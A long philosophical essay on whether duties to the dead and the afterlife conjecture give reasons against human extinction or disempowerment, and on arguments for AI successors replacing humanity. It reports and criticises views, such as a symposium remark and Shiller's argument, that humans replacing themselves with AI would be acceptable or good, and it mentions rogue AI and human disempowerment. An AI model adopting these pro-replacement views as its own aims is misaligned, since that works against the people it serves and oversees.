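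A debt to the dead could also affect who has to finish their work. In 1925 a relay of dog teams carried diphtheria serum across Alaska to Nome. If an aeroplane had flown it the last fifty miles, the earlier drivers would have had no complaint, because they wanted the serum to arrive. But if the last runner in an Olympic relay rode a motorcycle, the officials would disqualify the team, and the earlier runners would be furious. Whether a machine can finish what the dead began depends on whether their project was more like the serum delivery or the Olympic relay.

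Knutzen doesn't discuss this. On his account, further progress in science means that some future human beings carry the baton forward, and it doesn't matter which ones. He seems to assume that the runners will be human.

### A chain of lights

Knutzen raises an objection to his own view using an imagined case. People all over the world hold up lights, one after another, which together form a pattern that would be beautiful from space. The exercise is pointless because nobody will ever see the pattern and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. If future discoveries matter even when they make nobody better off, perhaps the unfinished-projects argument is an argument for completing a pattern of this kind.

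He has some sympathy with this worry, but he says that anyone who insists an achievement is pointless unless it improves welfare is just restating the view he rejects. He also points to differences between science and the lights. Science aims at something of genuine value, taking part in it can give meaning to a person's life, and people can understand it and care about how it turns out.

The last of these differences seems the most important. The pattern of lights is pointless largely because nobody can appreciate it. When a scientist discovers how cells divide, at least one person understands something that nobody understood before, and soon thousands do. If correct theories sat in a sealed archive and nobody could understand them, it would be much harder to say why they mattered. So Knutzen can answer the objection, but his answer works best if the goal of science is for people to understand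 nature, not just for the right theory to exist.

### Whose race?

One of the paper's anonymous reviewers asked whose business is supposed to be unfinished. For much of history, only privileged people in a few cultures could take part in science, and they sometimes pursued it at the expense of other people's worthwhile projects. Knutzen answers that "humanity's business" is a convenient label for any human projects of the right kind. A project doesn't have to belong to everyone for its loss to be bad, and science has very wide appeal. When two good projects conflict, he considers the choice between them a further question of justice.

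This answer is reasonable if we ask only what would be valuable, but less satisfactory if we also owe a debt to the dead. Suppose a colonial government closed a school where islanders taught navigation by the stars, and turned the building into a weather station. If we owe it to the early meteorologists to continue their records, we surely owe the navigators something too. The navigators may have the stronger claim, since they did not choose to stop.

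We can't avoid this problem by promising to finish only the good projects, because people disagree about which those are. Missionaries worked for generations, often at great personal sacrifice, to convert the whole world to Christianity, and their project is still incomplete. Whether it is part of humanity's unfinished business depends on whether Christianity is true. Science is a convenient example partly because few people think understanding nature is a bad goal.

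### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides a real case. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about prime numbers. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that Riemann's hypothesis puts a much tighter limit on how far the estimate can be from the actual count. According to Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), mathematicians tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years. In a well-known story, David Hilbert, one of the great mathematicians of the early twentieth century, said that if he woke up after sleeping for a thousand years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved it.

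On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis while working with Claude, the company's AI model. He said he guided the search himself and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that instead of an ordinary paper he released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct. Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that he called it an "unreadable travesty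 of slop".

Hilbert would presumably have asked next why the hypothesis is true, and it may be years before anyone can explain that properly. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao, who won the 2006 Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had understood them, and put this one last. He expects understanding it to take some time, though he notes that mathematicians can at least ask Alpöge for help.

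The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede had already described the gap between checking a proof and understanding it. Their paper *After Math* (2026), written in September, discusses an AI solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, teach and use elsewhere. In the past, nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas, so mathematicians rarely got a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a real solution needs both. By that standard, mathematicians have not finished solving the Riemann hypothesis, even though Alpöge and Claude have established that it is true.

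Twenty-five Fields medallists had made a similar point in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September. They argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. Normally, they said, mathematicians spend years discussing and simplifying a solution until students can learn it from a textbook. Without people willing to do that work, "the crucial human transmission chain between mathematicians would be lost". This chain sounds much like Knutzen's relay, but the medallists were worried about the health of their subject, the training of students, and whether AI companies give proper credit for earlier work, rather than about duties to the dead.

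An early answer can also get in the way of understanding. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao (2026) warned that an AI might solve the problem in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Engineers and weather forecasters can already simulate fluids well enough without a solution, so mathematicians valued the problem mainly for what they would learn by solving it. They could still look for the ideas behind a bare answer, but they might have less reason to, and fewer may try.

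Not every mathematician accepts this view. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians also rely on theorems they haven't digested, and he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". If the aim of mathematics is to discover what is true, a proof that nobody can read still does that.

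Nguyen is right that knowing the hypothesis is true is worth a lot, since mathematicians can now build on it. The comparison with finite simple groups is less convincing. No single person has mastered that whole proof, but the people who worked out its different parts understood them. Alpöge must understand a good deal of his own strategy, but probably no one has followed most of the 17 million lines. M. Levent Doğan's criticism, in a reply that appears alongside Nguyen's, is harder to answer. He agrees with the medallists about understanding, but points out that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for producing results. If that is often what mathematicians worked for, they can't be sure that their predecessors were all working for understanding.

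Many of those predecessors probably wanted both the result and an understanding of it. They have the result, and they share in the achievement. Tao says that, on a very early analysis, the proof appears to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theory connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. People built up those fields over decades, and Claude's part in the last leg doesn't cancel theirs. The work of understanding isn't finished, and if living mathematicians owe anything to Riemann and the people who followed him, they now owe them an effort to find out what the proof means.

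AI systems may soon be able to help with that as well, by turning the 17 million lines into a book that a good graduate student could follow. Students have always learned from explanations that other people wrote, and someone who works through the book and sees why the hypothesis is true has what earlier mathematicians were looking for, even if an AI wrote it. An inherited project whose goal is human understanding gives us a reason to avoid extinction, because it needs human readers. It gives us a much weaker reason to avoid disempowerment, because people who had lost control of their future might still be free to study mathematics.

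Disempowered humans would have less say over how mathematics developed. The medallists wrote that the future of mathematics will depend largely on the decisions of "the humans in control of this new technology". Mathematicians who dislike those decisions can still argue with the people who make them, and more than 7,200 signed the declaration within five days. If AI systems made the decisions and nobody could overrule them, the systems might explain any proof people asked about, but people could not insist on keeping a few problems to solve themselves.

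## A world without births: does meaning now depend on people later?

A mathematician studying the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis is finishing work that dead people began, but she also expects later people to read what she writes about it. If she learned that there would be no later people, she might wonder why she was bothering. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, thinks most of us are in much the same position, whatever we do. He argues that the living need humanity to continue for their own activities to keep mattering to them. His argument doesn't appeal to anything the dead gave or wanted.

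### The asteroid and the last generation

Suppose you knew that you would live to a normal age, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, starts with this case because the asteroid can't shorten your life or cause you any pain. If the news still dismays you, you must care about something besides your own experiences. The dismay is itself an experience, but you would feel it only because the asteroid already mattered to you. Scheffler also doubts that many people would decide whether to be sorry by weighing the torture and misery the asteroid would prevent against the joy it would destroy.

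The asteroid would also kill everyone you love who outlived you, many of them too early, which would be enough to horrify anyone. Scheffler therefore takes a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can live out a natural life. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, Scheffler explains that the dismaying fact is "simply that no new people would come into existence".

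Most of James's characters become apathetic. Suicides increase, and the government opens pornography shops because people are losing interest even in sex. The narrator, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, wine and nature, but rarely succeeds. A novel isn't evidence, and Scheffler relies only on what he calls the afterlife conjecture, that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become detached from them. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death.

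The youngest people in the infertile world also have a selfish reason for alarm, since they will grow old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler replies that people would still be appalled even if robots could keep the last generation comfortable. James's characters have also had a terrible shock, because they grew up expecting humanity to last. Scheffler thinks that people who had always known they were the last would be no better off, since they would never have acquired the confidence that James's characters lost. That is harder to believe, because such people might choose pursuits that don't depend on a future, just as someone who knows she will spend only a year in a city may find plenty to do there without planting an orchard.

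### A prediction and two further claims

The conjecture is a prediction about attitudes. Scheffler thinks we also accept two claims that go beyond psychology. The first is that many activities really are valuable only if there will be people later, and the second is that we are justified in caring about those activities only if there will be people later.

To bring these out, he imagines an all-powerful being that offers to make things matter again to people who have lost heart. It can give humanity a future or give everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe humanity has one. Either would cure the despair, but most people would think the drug a poor substitute, because it would make people attach importance to things that no longer deserved it.

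Imagining an infertile world shows what people believe about value, and as Scheffler accepts, those beliefs could be wrong. He finds it implausible that cancer research would keep its full value in such a world, but he is less sure about a historian planning a study of Bulgarian military history. If the historian lost heart, we couldn't tell from the thought experiment whether he was making a mistake, like a depressed person who thinks nothing is worth doing, or had discovered that the value of his work had always depended on its place in a continuing human history.

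### How our activities depend on later people

Cancer research depends on later people because a cure may take longer than any researcher's lifetime, and because most of its value would lie in sparing large numbers of people over many years. The same goes for making bridges safe in earthquakes and for much political reform. Scheffler is interested in the fact that people happily pursue goals that nobody will reach until after they are dead, rather than in the perhaps trivial point that they would give up on goals they could no longer reach. The end of humanity would make a researcher's work pointless, even though her own death does not.

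Travis Timmerman has objected that most of us aren't cancer researchers. Scheffler answers that people who can do this kind of work often choose it. His explanation also covers more modest pursuits, because he sees something close to a conceptual link between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. Roman Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, gives the example of home brewing. People may take it up for fun, but it is hard to imagine someone becoming passionate about the craft without wanting others to carry it on. Knutzen complained that this emphasis on preservation leaves out progress.

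Traditions and nations also help people feel at home in a future they won't see. Scheffler compares that future to "a party one had to leave early" rather than a gathering of strangers.

He is more tentative about pleasures that seem complete in themselves, such as good meals, novels and some understanding of physics. We think of these as parts of a good human life, and perhaps our idea of such a life assumes that it belongs to a chain of generations. If so, they might mean less to the last people on earth. This is the least convincing part of the argument. A good dinner lasts only an evening, and it isn't obvious why enjoying it should depend on whether anyone will be born next year.

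Scheffler allows for exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would remain important, though friends might have less to share if they had lost interest in everything else. Building a hotel in Monopoly would matter no less after the end of humanity, because it only ever mattered within the game.

Philosophers disagree about whether people would still find making art worthwhile in a world without births. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on Scheffler's lectures, thinks a composer could find great satisfaction in a string quartet that hardly anyone would live to hear. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will submerge the island soon after his death. Altshuler suspects Frankfurt wouldn't bother to write his reply to Scheffler, because writing is hard work and people can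 think an activity valuable without being able to make themselves do it. That seems right about replies to philosophers but less so about music, since plenty of people play the piano when no one else is home.

### Does the infertile world support the conjecture?

Our fears for the people we love distort our reactions to the asteroid, so Scheffler's argument has to rest mainly on the infertile world. That world may be less bleak than he supposes. Its inhabitants have decades left and other people to spend them with. A cancer researcher could look after patients who are already ill, and a schoolteacher could teach adults. The two scenarios also differ in more than whether our loved ones die early. Altshuler points out that protecting the African rhino from human beings would be pointless if an asteroid were about to destroy the earth, but might become more urgent if people were dying out, because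 the rhinos could outlive us.

The infertile world may also upset us for reasons that have little to do with humanity's future, such as the loneliness of the last few survivors. If we discount those reasons, we might feel sad and change our plans without suffering a general loss of meaning.

Scheffler can reply that he said "many" activities, not all, so his conjecture is consistent with a world in which people nurse the sick and protect rhinos. That is true, but it makes the conjecture more modest. People with a terminal diagnosis also abandon many of their plans, and some still find a great deal worth doing.

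### Do strangers matter more than our own survival?

Universal infertility would be a crisis, but world leaders hold no crisis meetings about the fact that everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century. Scheffler concludes that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love. He mainly means that our ability to value other things depends more on those strangers' existence. But he also says that he would not hesitate to choose an earlier death over a longer life as the only person left on earth.

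Altshuler thinks the comparison is unfair because we have always known that we will die and have chosen our projects accordingly. A fairer comparison, on this view, would be between the last generation and immortals who suddenly learn that they are mortal. An immortal who had planned to document the extinction of every star would have to give up the project, and might be as demoralised as anyone in James's novel.

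Mark Johnston's *Is Life a Ponzi Scheme?* (2014), a review for Boston Review, raises a different objection, that something can be necessary for everything we value without mattering more than what we value. The Big Bang was necessary for all of it, but nobody cares more about the Big Bang than about their children. Scheffler had considered a similar objection about oxygen. He answered that humanity's survival, unlike oxygen, matters to us in its own right, and that we would see humanity's end as a reason to lose heart, not just lose heart because of it. This is a good reply to the suggestion that later people are only a background condition, but it doesn't show that they matter more than we do.

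Johnston tries to devise a fairer test. He imagines that everyone he cares about belongs to an infertile tribe making up half of humanity, and that sacrificing the tribe now would allow a few more generations of strangers to be born. He doesn't know what he would choose, and he suspects that people's answers would partly reflect a wish to think well of themselves. The case against extinction needs only that later people matter to us a great deal, whether or not they matter more than the people we care about now.

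### A Ponzi scheme?

Johnston thinks Scheffler's view could make the value of human life work like a Ponzi scheme. In a Ponzi scheme, the organiser pays earlier investors with later investors' money, so the scheme collapses when nobody new joins.

Scheffler says that we need humanity to have a future. Johnston argues that, if so, we must also need it to have a future worth having. He would be at least as demoralised by a future in which people were "fully pacified fodder for the hungry aliens", or did nothing but appear on reality television. Johnston isn't discussing AI, but this addition is what the conjecture needs if it is to count against outcomes in which humanity survives. It also leads to trouble:

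1. People can live value-laden lives, in which they care about things and have good reason to, only if some later people do so as well.
2. Humanity will end one day, so there will be a last generation.
3. Nobody comes after the last generation, so its members do not live value-laden lives.
4. The same is then true of the generation before, and of every generation back to the first.

Johnston concludes that we should reject the first step. Music, conversation and raising children bring joys that don't need later people to validate them. He thinks even the last generation might feel thankful for all the good human lives had contained.

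The argument works only if the value of our lives depends entirely on later people, and Scheffler's exceptions imply that it doesn't. Suppose a life can have a value of up to 100. Friendship and other goods that don't depend on later people supply 60, and the remaining 40 varies in proportion to the value of the next generation's lives. The last generation's lives are then worth 60. The lives of the generation before are worth 60 plus 60% of 40, or 84. Going back two more generations, the values are 93.6 and then 97.4. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any independent share above zero. The shortfall from 100 shrinks with each generation we go back, though slowly if the independent share is small.

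Partial dependence also helps with the certainty that humanity will end. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. If homework would be pointless with the end a few years away, why isn't it pointless now? Scheffler suggests that we don't know how to fit billions of years into our everyday thinking about what matters. That may explain why we stay calm, but it doesn't show that we should. Partial dependence gives Alvy a better answer, because he will gain almost all of whatever he can gain from having successors.

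If the living depend mainly on the next few generations, however, this dependence gives them hardly any reason to prevent an extinction in five hundred years. Johnston makes a similar point about global warming, which might be tolerable from a self-regarding point of view if its worst effects came late enough. Dependence on the next few generations would still give the living a reason to prevent an extinction caused by AI within the next few decades.

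The philosopher Toby Handfield asks when human extinction should happen, given that it is certain to happen eventually. He argues that the main reasons to delay it will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may also favour delay for a time, but he expects them eventually to favour hastening extinction, which could leave our descendants with a tragic choice.

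### What do later people do for us?

Altshuler thinks we care about later people partly because they let us survive our own deaths in a small way. Parfit held that a person's survival consists in connections between mental states and can be a matter of degree. Death breaks the most direct connections, but a weaker one remains if someone has a thought in a hundred years because of something you wrote. Hans Morgenthau had a similar idea in 1961, when he warned that nuclear war would destroy the works through which people hope to live on.

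This account fits novelists better than it fits a woman who plants a wood for strangers and doesn't care whether they ever hear of her. Altshuler allows that people may have other reasons for caring about the future. His later chapter discusses Simone de Beauvoir, who thought that whatever we do is a "point of departure" for others. An engineer can want people to cross her bridge without wishing to live on through it.

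Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, also argues that much of the meaning in our lives comes from being attached to humanity's flourishing, whether or not we contribute to it. For example, a dying man who can do nothing more for anyone may still be glad that the children he hears outside will grow up.

In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Cholbi (2015) agrees that we have reason to hope humanity survives, but doubts that this reveals much about how we value things. Someone who thought only experiences had value could be distressed by what the last generation would go through, and someone who thought only consequences mattered could want humanity to last because a longer history would contain more good.

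Cholbi also questions the link between valuing something and wanting to preserve it, since we can value childhood without wanting to stay children for ever. He finds the reverse link more plausible, because anyone who wants to preserve something must see some value in it. But the childhood example is less damaging than it looks, because people who value childhood usually do want there to go on being children, and in the infertile world there won't be.

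### Attachment to humanity

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, puts more weight on what people already love and value. In a review of the book, Hilary Greaves lists its four kinds of reason. Reasons of interest come from the way our activities depend on humanity's survival. Reasons of love come from attachment to humanity itself, and reasons of valuation come from wanting good things to last, which often requires people to appreciate them. Reasons of reciprocity come from the fact that we benefit from being able to count on later generations, so we should do something for them in return.

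People who love humanity might want different things to continue. Scheffler says the causal and temporal chain of generations is what matters. Crocker (2021), writing on a personal blog, argues that we would still care about later people even if they were causally connected to us in a very unfamiliar way. Suppose the last people died, and a century later a machine thawed some frozen embryos and raised the children on our books and songs. Most people who love humanity would surely prefer this to nothing. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), holds that later beings needn't be biologically human at all, so they could include artificial offspring.

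Altshuler worries, conversely, that human survival may not be enough. The disappearance of our culture and our replacement by people with no interest in it might seem to us much like the end of the world. He notes that nationalists say something similar about immigration, and replies that cultures normally merge gradually, so newcomers can take up what we leave them.

Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2020) offers a reason to sustain humanity that, unlike love, doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. On this view, humanity has final value, and the right response to that value is to sustain humanity rather than to create as many happy people as possible. Similarly, someone who thinks the Welsh language is valuable for its own sake has a reason to keep it alive but no reason to maximise the number of Welsh speakers. Andreas Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued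 Human Survival* draws the same distinction between conserving something valuable and adding more flourishing lives. Someone who is neutral about adding extra lives can therefore still think that extinction would be a terrible loss.

Finneron-Burns observes in *'Humanity'* that Frick doesn't settle what humanity's survival consists in. Frick's example of generations that each vanish before the next appears suggests that survival requires more than a supply of human beings. If it also requires people who shape their own history, disempowerment could destroy part of what has final value while leaving everyone alive. Frick would need a reason to add that requirement, and he would also face the earlier question of how much misery humanity's final value could justify.

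### Evidence about ordinary people

Psychologists don't seem to have tested the afterlife conjecture directly. They can't make anyone believe that the species is dying out, and asking people how they would react yields only predictions, which may be too gloomy. Scheffler mentions Dan Moller's work, which draws on evidence that people are surprisingly resilient after losing a partner. He replies that Moller discusses losses that have already happened, whereas his own argument is about the prospect of a loss. But the last generation would live with that prospect for decades, and might get used to it.

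The nearest research concerns individual death. *A Sense of Continuity in Mortality?*, a study of science-oriented Finns, examined how people without supernatural beliefs might think that something of them continues after death, for example in other people's memories. The study did not establish whether these ideas serve the same psychological function as belief in heaven. It also mentions evidence that some atheists find comfort or added meaning in life's ending. This evidence is compatible with Scheffler's view, because he agrees that people can accept their own deaths and still find their activities worthwhile.

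The historical evidence is also hard to interpret. Altshuler describes how relaxed many Americans were about nuclear war in the early 1960s, when *Life* and *Time* ran stories about people leaving their shelters after a few days to rebuild. Their calm would be strong evidence against the conjecture if these Americans had expected extinction, but they expected to survive.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model that partly parallels Scheffler's contrast between our own deaths and the end of humanity. In the model, the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient, so they prefer to consume now. The risk of individual death also makes them more impatient, but reproduction can offset at least part of this effect. Scheffler hopes that recognising how much we depend on later generations will make us more determined to protect them. If the model is right, telling people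 that humanity is in danger could instead make them less willing to invest in its future.

### Is this a welfare-based argument in disguise?

Losing the sense that anything matters would make people's lives worse. If that is why extinction would be bad, Scheffler's argument is based on welfare, and differs from the usual welfare argument mainly by appealing to the welfare of people who already exist. Johnston reports that Susan Wolf and Frankfurt made a related point in their comments on the lectures. They thought Scheffler had shown that we have self-regarding reasons to want humanity to survive, not that we are less egoistic than we supposed. Scheffler replied that little depends on the word "egoism".

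The charge is fair if the argument rests only on the prediction that people would despair. We could prevent the despair without preventing extinction by hiding the truth or handing out Scheffler's drug. If everyone died tonight without warning, nobody would despair, so this reason against extinction would not apply.

The claim that activities would really lose their value is a little stronger, because neither lies nor drugs could restore the value of a cancer researcher's work. But many philosophers think that a life goes better if it contains real achievements, even if the person never learns of them. On their view, the researcher is worse off if her work achieves nothing, so the reason still concerns her welfare, though not her feelings. Metz's version has the same problem if the point of being attached to humanity is to give our own lives meaning.

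Attachment avoids the charge when the reason to act is humanity itself. If your sister needs a kidney, you have a reason to help because you love her, not because you would be miserable if she died. A pill that stopped you caring would spare you the misery, but you would be horrified if someone offered it as a solution. People who love humanity can say the same about its survival, and so can people who want science or music to last for its own sake. Frick's argument avoids the charge even more clearly, since it would hold even if no living person gained anything from humanity's future.

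If everyone freely decided to have no more children because they had stopped caring about humanity, they would no longer have Scheffler's reasons of love to continue it. But Frick could still say that they were letting something precious end, and people who believe in duties to the dead could still say that they were wronging those who came before.

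## AI successors: could machines inherit in our place?

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that AI could remain a tool. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

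Faggella argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries it for now but may not be the best carrier. If AI could spread it much further, and have kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, he thought we should let it. His guests disagreed about what should happen to people. Some hoped to merge with machines, and one biologist expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they have learned from human writing.

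If he is right, a debt to the dead may give us no reason to keep human beings around, because machines could carry on what the dead left. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler traces the general idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who suggested in 1988 that it might be desirable for AI to replace us, and to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who suggested the same in 1994. These writers discuss AI replacing humans, not humans surviving without control.

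### When replacement counts as survival

Under some definitions of "humanity", including two that Torres quotes, humanity could survive being replaced by machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The longtermists Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. On Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence that killed all *Homo sapiens* would count as humanity, so humanity would not have gone extinct. On Greaves and MacAskill's, this would be true only if the superintelligence had at least comparable moral status and counted as our descendant. Torres says that we could still call the killing a horrible catastrophe, but that it would be more like genocide than the murder of everyone. Two people who want to prevent "human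 extinction" may therefore want opposite things if they define "human" differently.

Bostrom has a partial defence, since his definition of existential catastrophe also includes intelligent life permanently losing its potential for desirable development. That presumably covers a superintelligence that spent eternity making paperclips, but it doesn't cover one that killed us and then flourished.

Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, imagines that environmental damage leaves our descendants with new inherited traits, so that biologists rightly classify them as another species. They still speak some of our languages and appreciate most of our art. Few people would say that humanity had died out, which is a good reason to define humanity broadly. But it is difficult to find a definition that includes these descendants and excludes a dangerous AI.

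Sauchelli thinks that whether machines could inherit in our place depends on what kind of thing we are. According to animalism, each of us is a living organism, so no machine without a biological body could be one of us. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind. Many people believe that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would go with it, which suggests they identify themselves with their minds. On this approach, if minds like ours can run on computers, an AI with the right sort of consciousness, memories and plans might be one of us. Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems qualify, mainly because it isn't clear that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

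These theories help answer who would survive, but choosing a definition can't settle what we owe the dead. If the Smiths agreed that "the Smith family" meant whoever lived in their house, a burglar who murdered them and moved in would keep the family going by that definition. But the definition wouldn't change what their grandparents wanted for the family or what they gave up for it.

### Artificial offspring

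The best-known argument that links AI successors to the meaning of our own lives is John Danaher's. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, starts from Scheffler's view that much of what we value depends on there being people later. By "artificial offspring" Danaher means machines that perceive the world and value things roughly as we do but are much less prone to illness and decay. The model is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who in one episode builds himself a daughter. The argument runs as follows:

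1. The lives that continue after our deaths are an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to sustain what gives our lives meaning.
3. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological children to provide such an afterlife.
4. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

The third step needs the most defence. Danaher points out that machines wouldn't need oxygen or food and could last long enough to travel between the stars, so they could outlive the earth. They might pursue science and art without tiring, and nobody would have to go through a pregnancy to create them. But Danaher wants their abilities to be within the human range or slightly beyond it, because minds very different from ours might stop caring about our projects.

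Danaher doesn't ask anyone to stop having children, since people could have both human and artificial offspring. So even if his argument succeeds, it only gives us a reason to create artificial descendants alongside human ones.

Danaher adapts Scheffler's asteroid case to argue that biology doesn't matter. In his version, the next generation will consist entirely of android-like beings with hopes and values similar to ours, and a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them all thirty days after your death. Danaher expects this to dismay us about as much as the original case. Perhaps it would, but that doesn't show that the androids could take our descendants' place. Most people would also be dismayed to learn that every elephant would die thirty days after they did, even though elephants couldn't take their descendants' place.

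### Insurance against extinction

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think human extinction would be a great loss and propose robot successors as a fallback. The proposal is meant for slow disasters, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, that would give people time to prepare. Lavazza and Vilaça base the idea on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot impersonate her sick daughter if the girl dies. Each robot would learn one person's voice, memories, tastes and affections, and would remain after humans died out.

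These robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would preserve part of the value that extinction would otherwise destroy. They could treat each other well, even without the motives that make human kindness moral in the usual sense. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until something like humans appeared again.

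Erler first worries that this plan accepts extinction too early. The effort of building successors might do more good if it went into preventing the disaster. The plan looks especially weak against a rogue AI. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might stop a hostile superintelligence, but Erler replies that a friendly network that powerful could presumably stop it before it killed us. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue AI might itself be a kind of successor, as Cain had descendants after he killed Abel. Erler thinks that a system built purely as a tool, which then pursued its goal whatever the consequences, would be unlikely to have the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor.

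Erler allows that it may be wise to plan for a catastrophe we can't be certain of preventing. That seems right, but it doesn't support replacing us with AI when no catastrophe is coming.

The other worry is that AI successors might not be conscious. Erler asks how many of us would want to extend our lives if we would spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of what we were doing. We might finish an ambitious novel in that time, but neither we nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. Erler also imagines a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that advance science and culture without anyone being aware of it. It's hard to see much value in either case. If unconscious robots later brought conscious beings back, that would be worth a great deal, but the robots would then matter as a means to that end, like a seed bank. Erler suggests reading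 Lavazza and Vilaça's argument as a case for trying to build conscious successors. That makes the argument much better, though conscious successors would also be much harder to build.

### Stepping aside for something better

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once we can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them, even if no disaster threatens us.

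The argument starts from the widely accepted view that it would be wrong to make ourselves a little richer by leaving future generations much worse off, even if our choice also changed who was born. Shiller then argues that if we have this duty not to make the future worse, we should also make it much better when we can do so at little sacrifice to ourselves. When our choices determine who will exist, we are choosing between groups of people rather than raising or lowering the well-being of particular people. If we have no reason to choose a better-off group, it is hard to explain why choosing a worse-off one would be wrong.

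Shiller also argues that human lives are far from the best that any creature could have. We age, get ill, want things we can't have, and are cruel to each other. Designers could leave all this out of their creations. If struggling against obstacles makes life better, they could include some hardship, since evolution is very unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount. Medicine might improve human beings too, but Shiller expects starting from scratch to be easier, and improved humans would still need farmland.

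Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final people would have their artificial progeny for company. Shiller says that dying out this way would be "the good and decent thing", but not that we are strictly obliged to do it. Readers who find the conclusion absurd may conclude that one of the argument's assumptions is false, but Shiller thinks they should then say which one.

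One could reject the assumption that we would lose little. Many people want children and grandchildren more than anything else, and if Scheffler is even partly right, the end of humanity would also be a loss for people who don't. Shiller could reply that the artificial progeny would make up for this, as Danaher claims.

Another answer relies on the No Complainants Claim. If we never build these creatures, none of them will exist to complain. Shiller considers it extreme to say that we owe little to future generations, but the No Complainants Claim is less sweeping than that. The claim's weakness is the non-identity problem, which is the starting point of Shiller's argument.

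Shiller's comparison also leaves out past people, since it weighs costs to the living against benefits to those who come later. If we also owe something to the dead, the comparison should include it. Whether that counts for or against replacement depends on what we owe them and what the successors are like.

### Three kinds of heir

The successors might be machines that talk and behave like people but are not conscious. They might be conscious but alien, with little interest in human history. Or they might be conscious machines that grew up in human families and learned our languages, songs and quarrels.

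It could be very hard to tell whether the machines we had made were conscious. Danaher says that we can only infer from behaviour that other people are conscious, and that the same evidence should be enough for machines. But we also know that other people have brains like ours and came into the world as we did. A machine that had learned from millions of human descriptions of grief would talk convincingly about grief whether or not it felt any. Lavazza and Vilaça note that advanced language models could easily pass one proposed test of machine consciousness, which asks about topics such as reincarnation and out-of-body experiences, unless their training prevented it. A generation that gave way to machines it believed were conscious might therefore leave no conscious successors.

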